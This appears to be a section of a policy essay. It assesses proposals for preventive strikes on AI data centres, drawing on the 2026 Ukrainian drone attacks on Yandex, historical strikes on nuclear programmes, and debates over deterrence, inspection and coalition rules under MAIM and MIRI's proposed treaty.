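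Ukraine retaliated against the Russian company Yandex with drone strikes on three of its data centres in four days. Yandex runs Russia's main search engine, as well as taxi, payment and cloud computing services and an AI model. The strike on 8 October shut down the site at Sasovo. A strike the next day partly disabled one in the Kaluga region, and another on 11 October completely shut down a third in Vladimir, according to Cybernews' *Drone attack takes another Yandex data center offline* (2026). Ukraine also hit sites belonging to Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, and the social network VKontakte.

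The attacks injured nine people, according to a regional governor quoted in *Ukraine hits second major tech site, expanding range of targets inside Russia* (Reuters, 2026). Many more lost services they relied on. *Ukraine Strike On 'Russian Google' Leaves Millions With No Access To Money* (NDTV) reports that a blogger in St Petersburg couldn't reach her money for four days and had trouble buying food for her child, and that others struggled to get into their homes because their digital keys had stopped working. Arbitration courts reportedly had to postpone hearings. The strikes on Vladimir also damaged electrical substations. By that Sunday morning, crews had restored heating, water and about 80% of the electricity in the affected areas, according to *Drones Strike Third Yandex Data Centre, Disrupts 80+ Services Across Russia* (The Free Press Journal).

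Most of Yandex's services began to return within weeks, but the buildings were slower to repair. *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex data centers caused disruptions in Russia* (UA.News) quotes a researcher who said that two sites were still offline and that no outsider knew the extent of the damage. *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reports that most experts expected repairs to take months or years. Russia requires companies to keep data in the country, whereas Ukraine had backups abroad.

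In another attack, on 2 December, Russian drones hit a data centre in the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. Russia's defence ministry said the Ukrainian army used it to process intelligence and satellite images. The Russian technology site CNews (2026) had no information on the damage.

### The damage to Yandex's AI

The Yandex attacks are the closest thing so far to a test of how strikes affect an AI developer. Two of the three supercomputers Yandex uses to develop its AI model are at Sasovo. UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes have set back the development of AI in Russia* (2026) reports the investigative outlet T-invariant's finding that all three shut down indefinitely. T-invariant estimated that cleaning the servers could take up to six months and that replacing damaged Nvidia chips would take years because of sanctions. Mikhail Klimarev, who heads a Russian internet freedom group, said the attacks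 put Russia far behind in the AI race.

If Yandex lost every machine it could use for training, the simple formula would give no finite delay, because better algorithms can't make up for having no chips. The delay would then depend on how soon the company could clean, replace or rent hardware. Russia also has difficulty buying chips, so it partly resembles a country facing MIRI's coalition from outside. The estimates of years fit the view that a strike causes the longest delay when the target can't rebuild.

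These estimates are shaky, though. Yandex has said little about the damage, and Cybernews reported at the time that it was unclear whether the supercomputers at Sasovo were damaged. Headlines such as CNA's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data centre in attack on AI ambitions* (2026) and Euronews' *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities* (2026) emphasised AI, but President Zelensky called the strikes a tit-for-tat response to Russia's attacks on Ukrainian data centres. The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026) reports that Russia's AI industry was already struggling to get chips and electricity before October. It will therefore be hard to tell how much of any later delay the strikes caused.

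Yandex is also much smaller than the leading AI developers. Its Vladimir site uses roughly 40 to 50 megawatts, about 3 to 4% of the supply at Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The three damaged sites were most of Yandex's main data centres. An attacker trying to stop American or Chinese AI would face dozens of large data centres, the government there could take over the remaining chips, and far more money would be available for repairs.

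UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet with links to the government, reports in *Ukrainian Drone Strikes Send Russian Companies Searching for Data Centers Abroad* that Russian companies have started looking for backup sites in Kazakhstan and Belarus. An AI developer could likewise move its training runs abroad, and UNIDIR warns that attacking chips in a neutral country could widen the war.

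## What attacks on nuclear programmes show

The 2026 attacks on data centres are too recent to show what a government does in the ten years after losing a data centre, but attacks on nuclear programmes have a longer history. In 1942 British commandos raided a plant in occupied Norway that supplied Germany's atomic research. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, counts more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on countries without nuclear weapons, and describes many more that governments planned and then dropped. Yudkowsky cites Israel's raid on Osirak, one of the attacks carried out, as a precedent for his alliance, while his critics can point to the invasion of Iraq in 2003.

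### Kennedy's approach to Moscow

In January 1963, President Kennedy told his National Security Council that the main purpose of the test-ban talks with the Soviet Union was to halt or delay China's atomic bomb. Over the following months, American officials tried to interest Moscow in joint action against the Chinese programme, and some were considering air strikes. This episode is the closest precedent for the United States and China joining forces against another country's AI project. Burr and Richelson (2000) reconstruct the episode from declassified documents in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*.

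In April 1963 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff considered ways to stop China's nuclear programme, including blockades, sabotage, conventional bombing and a tactical nuclear weapon. They called open force unrealistic because China might retaliate, and might break any promise it made under pressure. But they thought Soviet cooperation could make the difference between a wider war and China quickly giving in on the issue. A Pentagon official drew up a plan that began with Soviet persuasion and ended with joint air strikes. At a White House meeting on 21 June, the head of the US arms control agency suggested that, with Moscow's agreement, there could be "an accidental drop on their facilities", according to Unredacted's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014).

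In May the Soviet ambassador refused to discuss China and complained instead about a planned NATO missile force that would give West Germany a say in nuclear decisions. Kennedy considered giving up that force to win Soviet help, but his secretary of state objected that the allies were too deeply involved in it. In July Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow to find out whether Nikita Khrushchev would act against China's programme, or accept American action. Khrushchev wasn't interested. He said nuclear weapons would make China more restrained, and he could hardly plan an attack on a fellow communist state with the Americans.

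By 1969 Soviet and Chinese troops were fighting on their border, and the Soviet Union was threatening China's nuclear sites. President Nixon, who wanted better relations with China, was less worried than the Soviets. Both superpowers had feared a Chinese bomb, but they were never both worried enough at the same time to act together. MIRI imagines a coalition forming when one great power is fairly sure that superintelligence is fatal and the other has serious doubts about going ahead. The 1963 talks suggest that this much concern may not be enough, especially if the more worried government can get the other's help only by giving up something its allies want.

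The United States also considered acting without Moscow. In September 1963 Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, proposed a commando raid. Kennedy asked whether anyone could fly 300 to 500 men to a distant nuclear site without being shot down. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Considered '64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free*, President Lyndon Johnson and his advisers tentatively rejected an unprovoked American strike a year later but kept joint action with Moscow as an option.

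Officials disagreed about how much a Chinese bomb would matter. Robert Johnson of the State Department, who wrote a study of direct action, thought the danger didn't justify great political harm or military risks. Rostow (1964) wrote in the cover note, in *The Bases for Direct Action Against Chinese Communist Nuclear Facilities*, that the study reflected a broad consensus among the agencies that had discussed it. George Rathjens of the arms control agency replied to Johnson that destroying the facilities would discourage other countries from building bombs. Burr notes in *The United States, China, and the Bomb* that this recommendation didn't appear in the final report of the committee Rathjens was assisting.

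China tested its first bomb on 16 October 1964. The day before, American intelligence had estimated that a test would come within six to eight months. Its analysts had also expected a plutonium bomb, partly because they had mistaken a uranium plant at Baotou for a plutonium reactor, but the bomb used uranium. A strike planned to cut off China's plutonium would have been based on a mistake about how China was making its bomb.

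Burr and Richelson conclude that an attack on China's nuclear programme would have done far more harm than good, since China remained a cautious power. Someone who expects ASI to kill everyone will say that, unlike with China, there would be no chance to recover from a decision not to attack. That is a fair reply if they are right about ASI. But Kennedy was also certain of the danger when he expected a Chinese test to be perhaps the worst event of the decade, and later events did not bear him out.

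### Osirak

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. The reactor was open to inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. Israel acted alone and on its own authority. Its prime minister, Menachem Begin, said that without the attack Saddam Hussein would have built several bombs and caused another Holocaust.

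Twelve days later, all fifteen members of the UN Security Council backed *Resolution 487 (1981)*, which condemned the attack as a clear violation of the UN Charter. They noted that Iraq had belonged to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) since 1970, that the IAEA had found its safeguards satisfactory, and that Israel had never joined the treaty. They said Iraq deserved redress and called on Israel to open its nuclear sites to inspection, but they imposed no penalty. Farley argues in *Israel's Deadly Air Force Took out Saddam Hussein's Only Nuclear Reactor* that the condemnation had little lasting effect and that the raid later became respectable.

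Historians still disagree about whether the attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor worked. Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, used new Iraqi sources and found that the attack prompted Iraq to start a secret weapons programme, which it hadn't had before, but also forced it to take a slower technical route. Ten years later, despite this slower route and gross inefficiency, Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build nuclear weapons. USC Dornsife quotes her as calling Iraq's earlier effort "directionless and disorganized". Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, also doubts that the raid delayed Iraq much, partly because the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium.

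The raid destroyed a reactor that inspectors could visit, and Iraq replaced it with a programme they couldn't see. Defenders of the raid can reply that Saddam might have decided to build a bomb anyway, and would then have had a reactor to start with. That can't be ruled out, but the raid is still a discouraging precedent for bombing a data centre, because a government that lost a commercial AI site might also start a secret military project.

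### Iraq with a mandate and without one

In November 1990 the Security Council authorised force to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, which Iraq had invaded that August. The Soviet Union voted in favour and China abstained. During the war that followed, American aircraft bombed many Iraqi nuclear sites. According to Fuhrmann, many of the bombs missed, and some facilities survived partly because the United States didn't know they existed or where they were.

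The ceasefire did more than the bombing to end Iraq's nuclear weapons programme. It required Iraq to give up the programme and let inspectors find and dismantle what was left, while sanctions made it hard to buy replacements. Iraq never rebuilt the programme. This is the most successful case, and the only one in which the attackers had the Security Council's authority to use force. But the Council had authorised a war over Kuwait, so the case doesn't show that governments would approve one to stop a weapons programme.

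The United States and its allies used force twice more in the 1990s. In January 1993 American cruise missiles hit a uranium enrichment plant at Zaafaraniyah to punish Iraq for obstructing inspections. In December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq again. Their stated aim was to weaken its banned weapons programmes, but only one of the targets seems to have been connected to nuclear work. The weapons inspectors had left just before the bombing and did not return for almost four years.

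The United States led the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, and more than forty governments declared their support. The Security Council hadn't authorised it, and France, Russia and China opposed it. Inspectors had returned to Iraq the previous November. The head of the IAEA told the Council less than two weeks before the invasion that they had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. American investigators later concluded that Iraq had ended the programme in 1991.

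A large coalition had therefore acted on false intelligence, although inspectors had told it they could find nothing. If the Americans had needed Russian and Chinese consent, they wouldn't have invaded. That supports MIRI's idea of making rivals work together, but Article XII doesn't require one rival to convince another before striking.

### Syria

In September 2007 Israel bombed a reactor that Syria was secretly building at al Kibar with North Korean help. Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, had first asked President George W. Bush to do it. In his memoir, quoted by Fuhrmann, Bush writes that the mission would have been easy but that bombing a sovereign country without warning or an announced justification would have caused "severe blowback". Israel went ahead alone, again without UN authority.

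Syria bulldozed the ruins, apparently to keep inspectors from learning more. The IAEA concluded in 2011 that the building had very likely been a reactor. Syria isn't known to have built another, and few governments condemned the attack. Islamic State later captured the surrounding area, so defenders of the attack can argue that it may have kept a reactor out of the group's hands.

Al Kibar is the strongest example in favour of a single state acting alone. Israel's intelligence was right, the reactor hadn't started operating, and a coalition that had to persuade the Security Council would probably have let Syria finish it. But Syria had only one main site, depended on foreign help and had little ability to retaliate.

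### Iran

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and the United States joined by striking Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. Neither had Security Council authorisation. There was good evidence that Iran had material it could turn into weapons. According to PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify*, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60%, not far from the 90% used in weapons. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, said this could be enough for ten bombs but didn't mean Iran had one.

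A researcher quoted by Scientific American said the 2025 strikes had set back Iran's enrichment programme. The length of the delay is disputed. *Issues of Iran's Highly Enriched Uranium* (2026), from the Polish research institute PISM, contrasts an estimate of up to 24 months with one of 8 to 12 months by independent experts.

Iran also stopped cooperating with the IAEA, so inspectors could no longer check the uranium. In November 2025 the agency's board voted 19 to 3, with 12 abstentions, to tell Iran to comply fully, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. China and Russia voted against. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* reports that the agency still believed the uranium hadn't left the sites but couldn't confirm this.

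The United States and Israel attacked Iran again at the end of February 2026, and their leaders repeatedly gave its nuclear programme as a main reason. The IAEA's next reports showed very little change, according to The Algemeiner's *First IAEA Report on Iran's Nuclear Program Since February Shows Little Change*. That may be partly because inspectors could see so little. Ynetnews' *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* reports that most of the highly enriched uranium was probably still near Isfahan. All Israel News, citing Bloomberg, reports that the IAEA could no longer draw any conclusion about the material and that its concerns might be greater than before June 2025.

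Centrifuges take years to produce a stock of highly enriched uranium, much as chips take months to produce a model's weights. In both cases, an attacker can destroy the machines and leave the product intact. Unlike Iran with its uranium, a developer can also copy its weights to another country in advance.

Scher and colleagues cite the 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear sites as evidence that keeping machines in a few declared places limits a state's ability to break out. Having the centrifuges in a few known places did make them easier to bomb, but the strikes also left the IAEA unable to monitor Iran's uranium. MIRI's proposed treaty also relies on inspectors, who could lose access in the same way after a strike on a member state.

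### The statistical studies

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) collected every case they could find from 1941 to 2000 in which one state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, another's nuclear facilities, and tested which conditions made this more likely. The main ones were past violent conflict between the two states, a highly autocratic government in the target state, and conflicting foreign policy interests.

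Their estimate for violent conflict is 2.845, where any number above zero means that past violence makes an attack more likely. The standard error is 1.006, which gives a 95% range of roughly 0.9 to 4.8, so the direction of the effect is fairly clear but its size is uncertain. Other researchers reran the original data and code and got the same result, but they didn't test it under different assumptions.

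Fuhrmann and Kreps found no sign that fear of retaliation or international condemnation deters attackers. Yet Fuhrmann's survey describes leaders who held back for those reasons, including Bush over Syria and Indian officials over Pakistan. The findings differ possibly because the dataset includes attacks that leaders considered and then abandoned. It may therefore be a better guide to who becomes interested in an attack than to who carries one out. The United States and China fit all three conditions, but they also did in 1963, and no attack followed.

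A later study by the same two researchers examines whether attacks work, using 16 cases between 1942 and 2007. The peacetime attacks delayed the target's programme only modestly. The wartime attacks were less effective, because the attackers often missed or didn't know where the important sites were. The successful attacks came well before the target was close to a bomb, which is also when international law gives an attacker the least justification. Supporters of strikes on data centres face the same problem, since the model of strikes on AI compute also favours attacking before there is clear evidence of danger.

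### Chips and uranium

The comparison between AI and nuclear weapons depends mostly on the idea that both have a physical bottleneck. Making a bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium, and training a frontier model requires many advanced chips.

The two main routes to a nuclear bomb were fairly well known by the mid-1950s, but few countries have built one since, largely because the material is so hard to make. The spread of knowledge didn't remove that obstacle, because physics sets the minimum amount of uranium a bomb needs. Chips are the equivalent obstacle in AI, but they become less of one as knowledge spreads, because better algorithms need fewer of them.

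Inspectors can weigh uranium and measure how enriched it is, and civilian power stations don't need weapons-grade material. A chip used to train a dangerous model, however, looks the same as one used to answer customers' questions. But stockpiled chips lose their value within years, whereas Iran could leave its uranium in a tunnel for decades.

A state whose programme is attacked may also switch to another method, as Iraq did after the strike on Osirak. An AI developer might train on scattered hardware or build on a model that someone else has published. Those methods may be much worse, but Iraq's alternative was also worse, and it still brought the country very close to building a bomb.

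MIRI thinks the comparison with non-proliferation has limits. Non-proliferation is meant to keep an existing technology out of the wrong hands, and the NPT let five countries keep their nuclear weapons. MIRI's ban would cover the superpowers and the research itself, so a state that wanted to cheat would have to hide years of research as well as a final training run. This partly answers the problem of better algorithms, but the ban would rely on governments controlling what researchers learn, which they have found harder than controlling uranium.

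### Inside and outside the treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has no clause like Article XII, but past attacks show what has happened to both members and non-members. Most of the attacks and plans listed here come from Fuhrmann's survey.

| State | NPT status at the time | Attacks made or considered | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Member | Iran bombed it in 1980, Israel in 1981, the United States in 1991, 1993 and, with Britain, 1998 | None |
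| Syria | Member | Israel bombed it in 2007 | None |
| Iran | Member | Iraq bombed it from 1984, Israel and the United States in 2025 and 2026 | None known |
| North Korea | Member until 2003 | The United States considered an attack in 1994 | First test in 2006 |
| China | The treaty didn't exist yet | The United States considered an attack in 1963–64 | First test in 1964 |
| India | Outside | Pakistan considered an attack in 1984 | First test in 1974 |
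| Pakistan | Outside | India considered attacks several times in the 1980s | First tests in 1998 |
| Israel | Outside | Egypt planned an attack in 1967, and Iraqi missiles missed in 1991 | Yes, undeclared |
| South Africa | Outside until 1991 | The Soviet Union considered an attack in the 1970s | Built, then dismantled |

Iraq, Syria and Iran all belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty when foreign aircraft bombed them. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built nuclear weapons. A treaty meant to prevent even one superintelligence would fail if it had the same record. In 1994 the United States was prepared to risk a war with North Korea but made a deal instead, which held only for a time.

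These attacks don't show that joining the NPT invites attack. Attackers chose enemies they feared and could reach, and Syria was breaking the rules when Israel bombed it. But membership didn't protect Iraq in 1981, when Israel bombed a reactor that had passed inspection. The Security Council called that raid a serious threat to the whole inspection system. A government deciding whether to put its chips in declared buildings under MIRI's treaty would want a good reason to expect better treatment than Iraq received.

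### Coalitions and single states

No two rival powers in Fuhrmann's survey jointly attacked a nuclear programme, although several governments looked for unlikely partners. Israel approached Iran about attacking Iraq's facilities in 1977, but Iran wasn't interested. The Soviet Union asked the United States to help destroy a South African plant, but got no encouragement. After the Osirak raid, Libya asked Iraq and the Soviet Union to help it attack Israel's Dimona reactor, but neither showed much interest. The states that did attack jointly were already on the same side, such as the United States and Britain in 1998 and the United States and Israel in 2025.

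Coalitions seem to matter most after the bombing. One air force was enough to destroy Osirak or al Kibar, but only a broad group of states could keep inspectors in Iraq and maintain sanctions for years. In Iran, the attackers had the world's strongest air force but lacked that broad agreement, and China and Russia wouldn't even back a demand for full inspections. A coalition that included both the United States and China would have an advantage after a strike on a data centre, provided its members agreed on what to do next.

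A coalition's size matters less than whether any member can block a mistaken attack. More than forty governments backed the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and the intelligence that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction was still wrong. Requiring a rival's consent would have prevented that war, but it would probably also have prevented Israel's 2007 strike on Syria's reactor.

This evidence comes from very few cases. The attacks Fuhrmann lists on states without nuclear weapons were aimed at only four programmes, those of Germany, Iraq, Iran and Syria. The 16 attacks in the later study are not independent tests, because the Allies attacked the Norwegian plant several times and Iraq repeatedly bombed the same Iranian power station. Only one case is a war with a UN mandate. Nobody can know what the targeted states would have done without the attacks, and attackers tended to choose targets where they expected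 to succeed. Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 each had one main site, like a small country with a single large data centre. The United States and China have dozens of large data centres, and both have nuclear weapons. The survey includes only one attack on a nuclear-armed state's programme, Iraq's attempt to hit Dimona in 1991, and the missiles didn't come close.

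## Whether the threat would deter or lead to war

Nobody has to carry out a threat that works, so past attacks on nuclear sites can't show how often the fear of attack kept a government from building a bomb. Most people who want states to be ready to strike data centres hope the threat will work without a strike. Critics think the threat would be too vague to stop anyone and could start a war instead.

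### What a deterrent threat needs

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis, applies a checklist from deterrence theory to the MAIM thesis. The state making the threat has to draw a line that nobody can cross by accident or get around, and it has to be able to tell when someone crosses that line. Others must believe that it has the means and the will to act. The losses it threatens have to outweigh what the other side hopes to gain, and the other side has to care about losses at all.

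The checklist omits assurance, which matters just as much. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in the 1960s that a gunman's threat to shoot if you take another step works only if you also believe he won't shoot if you stop.

Deterrence theorists distinguish denial, a threat to wreck the project itself, from punishment, a threat to hurt its owner in other ways. Denial usually carries less risk of escalation, according to MIRI, but it may not deter anyone unless the project is nearly certain to fail.

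A nuclear power deters by promising to retaliate after an attack, while MAIM has states act before a rival finishes its AI project. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that sabotage can match the success of nuclear deterrence, partly because retaliation would be less reliable and victims might not know who had attacked them. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that MAIM requires neither reliable retaliation nor knowledge of the attacker, because a developer who expects sabotage has a reason to hold back even if he never learns who did it.

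*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, by Delaney of the think tank IAPS, has since put numbers on the argument. In its scenario, the United States is in the lead and China is deciding whether to attack. Delaney gives a 70% chance that China would expect an American ASI to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would do enough damage to delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is about 25%. These are one researcher's guesses, but he evidently thinks that China would probably be frightened and that its fear would probably not lead to a stable balance.

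### Saying where the line is

Under the MAIM proposal, rivals would act against an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people and each generation builds the next. Hendrycks and Khoja think sabotage would clearly be justified once a huge fleet of AIs was doing this. MIRI objects that laboratories approach that point gradually. AI systems take over a little more of the research each month, and no particular month's change justifies a missile strike. A government could also keep every step small on purpose, a tactic known as salami slicing.

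Waiting for full automation would also leave little time to react. If automated AI research led to superintelligence within days or weeks, the project could succeed before anyone had confirmed what was happening. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, according to most projections, the process would take months to years. That would be long enough to react, but a government that relied on this forecast would risk its survival if the forecast were wrong.

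Even an honest developer would struggle to stay within a limit based on what a model can do. A model that writes better software is probably also better at AI research. Developers can't reliably predict how much better the next model will be, and they keep finding ways to make a model more capable after its main training run.

Hendrycks and Khoja also deny that deterrence needs a precise red line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the threshold. Laws that use vague words like "reasonable" still restrain people. Delaney gives the example of Russian jets and drones near NATO countries. Nobody has defined when NATO would shoot one down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that NATO never would.

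These are good examples, but in each of them the offender knows what he has done. A pilot knows when he has entered foreign airspace, and a hacker knows when he has blacked out a city. A leader whose laboratories are automating their research may sincerely think he is nowhere near the line, because his own engineers can't tell him where it is. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a threshold can be too vague to work, and they give the example of "AGI", which is the threshold in the CNAS scenario.

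In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the think tank RAND, Michael Mazarr doubts that there will be any threshold. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, sooner in some fields than in others, with years between a discovery and its military use. If he is right, there would be no obvious moment to attack, but also less reason to, because no single advance would let one country dominate the rest.

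MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Its later treaty also sets an early line, by limiting training runs. A numerical limit solves most of the problem of stating the line, because anyone can understand it, but rivals are less likely to believe that others would act to enforce a limit set this early. A leader who trains a fairly ordinary model just above it may doubt that anyone would risk a war over it, and could be right. Rivals would believe that others would fight over a line close to the real danger, but they couldn't agree on where that line was.

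### Recognising a dangerous project

Early-warning satellites can detect a missile's hot exhaust soon after launch, and missiles have no commercial use. A dangerous training run gives no such signal, because from outside the data centre it looks like ordinary use, such as answering customers' questions.

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold describes how American analysts could overestimate or underestimate China's progress. They might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was about to pull ahead, when it was really preparing a national cloud computing service. Or they might watch the chips closely and miss a new kind of model that needed far fewer of them. The release of DeepSeek-R1 surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations, and its developers attributed its low cost partly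 to better algorithms, which spy satellites can't photograph.

Arnold adds that at least a dozen American laboratories work on frontier AI, some at several sites, and that Chinese laboratories are probably harder to infiltrate. A government that feared sabotage would also have a reason to spread false information about how far behind it was. Hendrycks, MAIM's main defender, edits the publication that ran Arnold's essay.

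Even a good intelligence agency would raise many false alarms, because most large training runs are harmless. Suppose, for illustration, that an agency watches 100 large runs, one of which is dangerous. It detects 90% of dangerous runs and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. On average, it will raise about five false alarms and 0.9 true ones, so each alarm has only about a 15% chance of being correct.

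The agency could require stronger evidence before raising the alarm. If it then flagged only one harmless run in a thousand but missed half of the dangerous ones, about 83% of its alarms would be correct. MIRI thinks that missing one dangerous run could kill everyone, while a country targeted by mistake would care much more about false alarms. No standard of evidence will satisfy both, and better intelligence would reduce this conflict but not eliminate it.

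The fear of missing something could push both sides towards attacking early. Each might expect the other to strike if a breakthrough seems near, and so decide to strike first. In a 2025 critique that Mazarr quotes, he and two RAND colleagues warned that MAIM could lead to a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Karl Mueller thinks that what leaders believe about AI matters more to stability than what it can really do. The contributors disagree about how to reduce the danger. Sarah Kreps thinks the riskiest time is a long period before AGI when nobody knows what their rivals have, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage replies, in effect, that fast races make people careless. Kreps's plan depends heavily on openness, because a fast race in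 secret would combine the carelessness Brundage fears with the uncertainty about rivals that she fears.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond that bad intelligence is a problem in any race to artificial superintelligence, with or without Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). This is largely true, since China's chip stockpile would look suspicious either way. But a government that has already planned an attack and publicly promised to carry it out can go to war over a misreading more quickly than one that has done neither.

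### What inspectors could settle

Inspectors with access to a declared data centre could count its chips. With monitoring equipment, they could probably also estimate how much computation a training run had used, and so whether it had broken a limit like MIRI's. Hendrycks and Khoja also suggest technology that confirms where chips are. These measures would greatly reduce false alarms of the kind Arnold describes, because China could show that its new chips were running a cloud service.

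Inspectors at one data centre would learn nothing about an undeclared cluster elsewhere. They also couldn't tell how capable a model would become after further work, or what the government meant to do with it. No inspection could settle whether 10²⁴ FLOP is the right limit, so two governments could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether a training run was dangerous.

In the same collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe say that AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control. Civilian and military AI are often the same, so inspectors who looked closely enough to tell them apart would also see a country's military and commercial secrets. They suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel that makes military AI visibly different from civilian AI, for example by running it on distinct hardware. This would help with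 military systems, but an ASI that escaped from a civilian laboratory would have passed inspection as civilian. The American think tank NIPP is even more sceptical. It argues that counting and capping works for weapons, but that AI is a general-purpose technology and the real contest is over industrial inputs.

Another problem with MAIM is that the threat of sabotage is meant to make rivals accept inspections, but, as MIRI points out, a government needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat. It could instead threaten to sabotage something easier to find, such as ordinary data centres, unless rivals accepted inspections, but this would be blackmail, which states usually resist. A treaty signed before either side had a dangerous project would avoid this problem, if both sides could be persuaded to sign.

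### Whether anyone could and would act

MIRI doubts that sabotage would do more than slow a determined country, because its developers could restore a saved copy of the model. Even Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. Abecassis has watched tabletop exercises in which teams playing the United States and China sabotaged each other's projects, and he had yet to see the attacks, even with missiles, halt AI development. The sample of games was small, and the referees had to guess what an attack would do.

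Mazarr and his RAND colleagues think neither superpower could hit the hundreds of relevant targets in the other without nuclear weapons. If so, a threat to stop a superpower with conventional strikes is partly a bluff. A smaller country with one or two large sites couldn't assume that a threat against it was a bluff.

The RAND critics also point out that a threat relying only on denial gives a leader little reason to give in. Giving in ends his project, while refusing ends it only if the attack comes and succeeds. Mazarr adds that a country which reached superintelligence before the attack could prevent the attack, so the threat might encourage leaders to hurry. Denial works better on a government that hasn't yet paid for its data centres, because stopping then saves money.

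Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM would be useful even against a leader who refused to stop. Such a leader would have to spend heavily on protecting his sites, might avoid the riskiest kinds of research, and would reveal his intentions by refusing to negotiate. This is a sensible defence, but it lowers the standard for success from stopping a project to slowing it.

Whether leaders would be willing to attack is harder to judge. Delaney points out that missile strikes on another country's civilian AI projects are far outside normal behaviour, whereas cyberattacks are already routine. China would fear retaliation, and American officials might ignore its threats because it has issued many "final warnings" that were followed by little action. China could show that it was serious by starting with small attacks and moving up MAIM's escalation ladder. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change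 as governments understand the danger, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

China may not want to stop the United States from reaching AGI first, in which case a threat of Chinese strikes wouldn't deter anyone. Mueller thinks China might be content to let Americans get there first, copy them quickly and put the technology to better use. That plan would give China a reason to steal American research but not to bomb it. According to Mazarr, most reports suggest that Chinese experts see a gradual competition with no approaching moment of defeat.

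### Leaving those who comply alone

A government that gives up a project wants to know that its rivals won't attack it anyway or take advantage of its restraint. Libya abandoned its nuclear weapons programme in 2003, and eight years later NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow its leader. Other governments will remember this when asked to give up their AI chips.

MIRI's treaty offers some assurance because the great powers would stop their own projects too, but a threat from a rival that is still racing offers very little. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think preventive war is especially plausible when a country can't credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate others.

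Such a promise is hard to make credible, because people usually believe a promise when breaking it would bring consequences, and a country with a decisive advantage might not face any. Delaney suggests that the United States could build its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, and to block any attempt to build a replacement without this safeguard. He doubts that it would accept such a strict limit. But he also thinks that if China were worried enough to attack, it would probably be willing to limit its own AI in return for an American slowdown, which would make a deal much easier.

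Mazarr would drop the threat of strikes but keep the assurance, with the United States and China formally promising not to attack each other's AI projects. He also wants both countries to spread out and protect their data centres so that an attack would achieve little. He compares this to the Cold War, when neither side could gain from striking first because the other could still retaliate. His plan would make war over AI less likely if superintelligence arrives gradually and people can control it. If they can't, the same protection would make the projects harder to stop.

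### When several states make the threat

Most published criticism of MAIM considers only two countries. Adding more countries makes the threat more or less believable, depending on who has to agree before anyone can act.

Letting any member of a coalition strike alone makes both intended and mistaken strikes more likely than requiring all members to agree. Suppose three states have promised to strike, and each would keep its promise half the time. The chance of a strike is 87.5% if any of them may act alone and 12.5% if all three must agree. If each also has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding to attack a harmless site, the chance of a mistaken strike is about 14% when any may act alone and one in 8,000 when all must agree. The 50% and 5% figures are invented, and the calculations hold only if the states judge independently. Allies who share intelligence will often be wrong together, as in Iraq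 in 2003.

MIRI's Article XII lets any party act without a vote. This makes it likely that someone will respond to a real breach, but it also creates more chances for a false alarm. Requiring the United States and China to agree would make innocent countries much safer, though it would greatly weaken the deterrent.

Another advantage of a coalition is that its members share the blame, so a government that would hesitate to start a war alone may be willing to start one with others. If both great powers belong, a smaller country also has nobody to turn to for protection.

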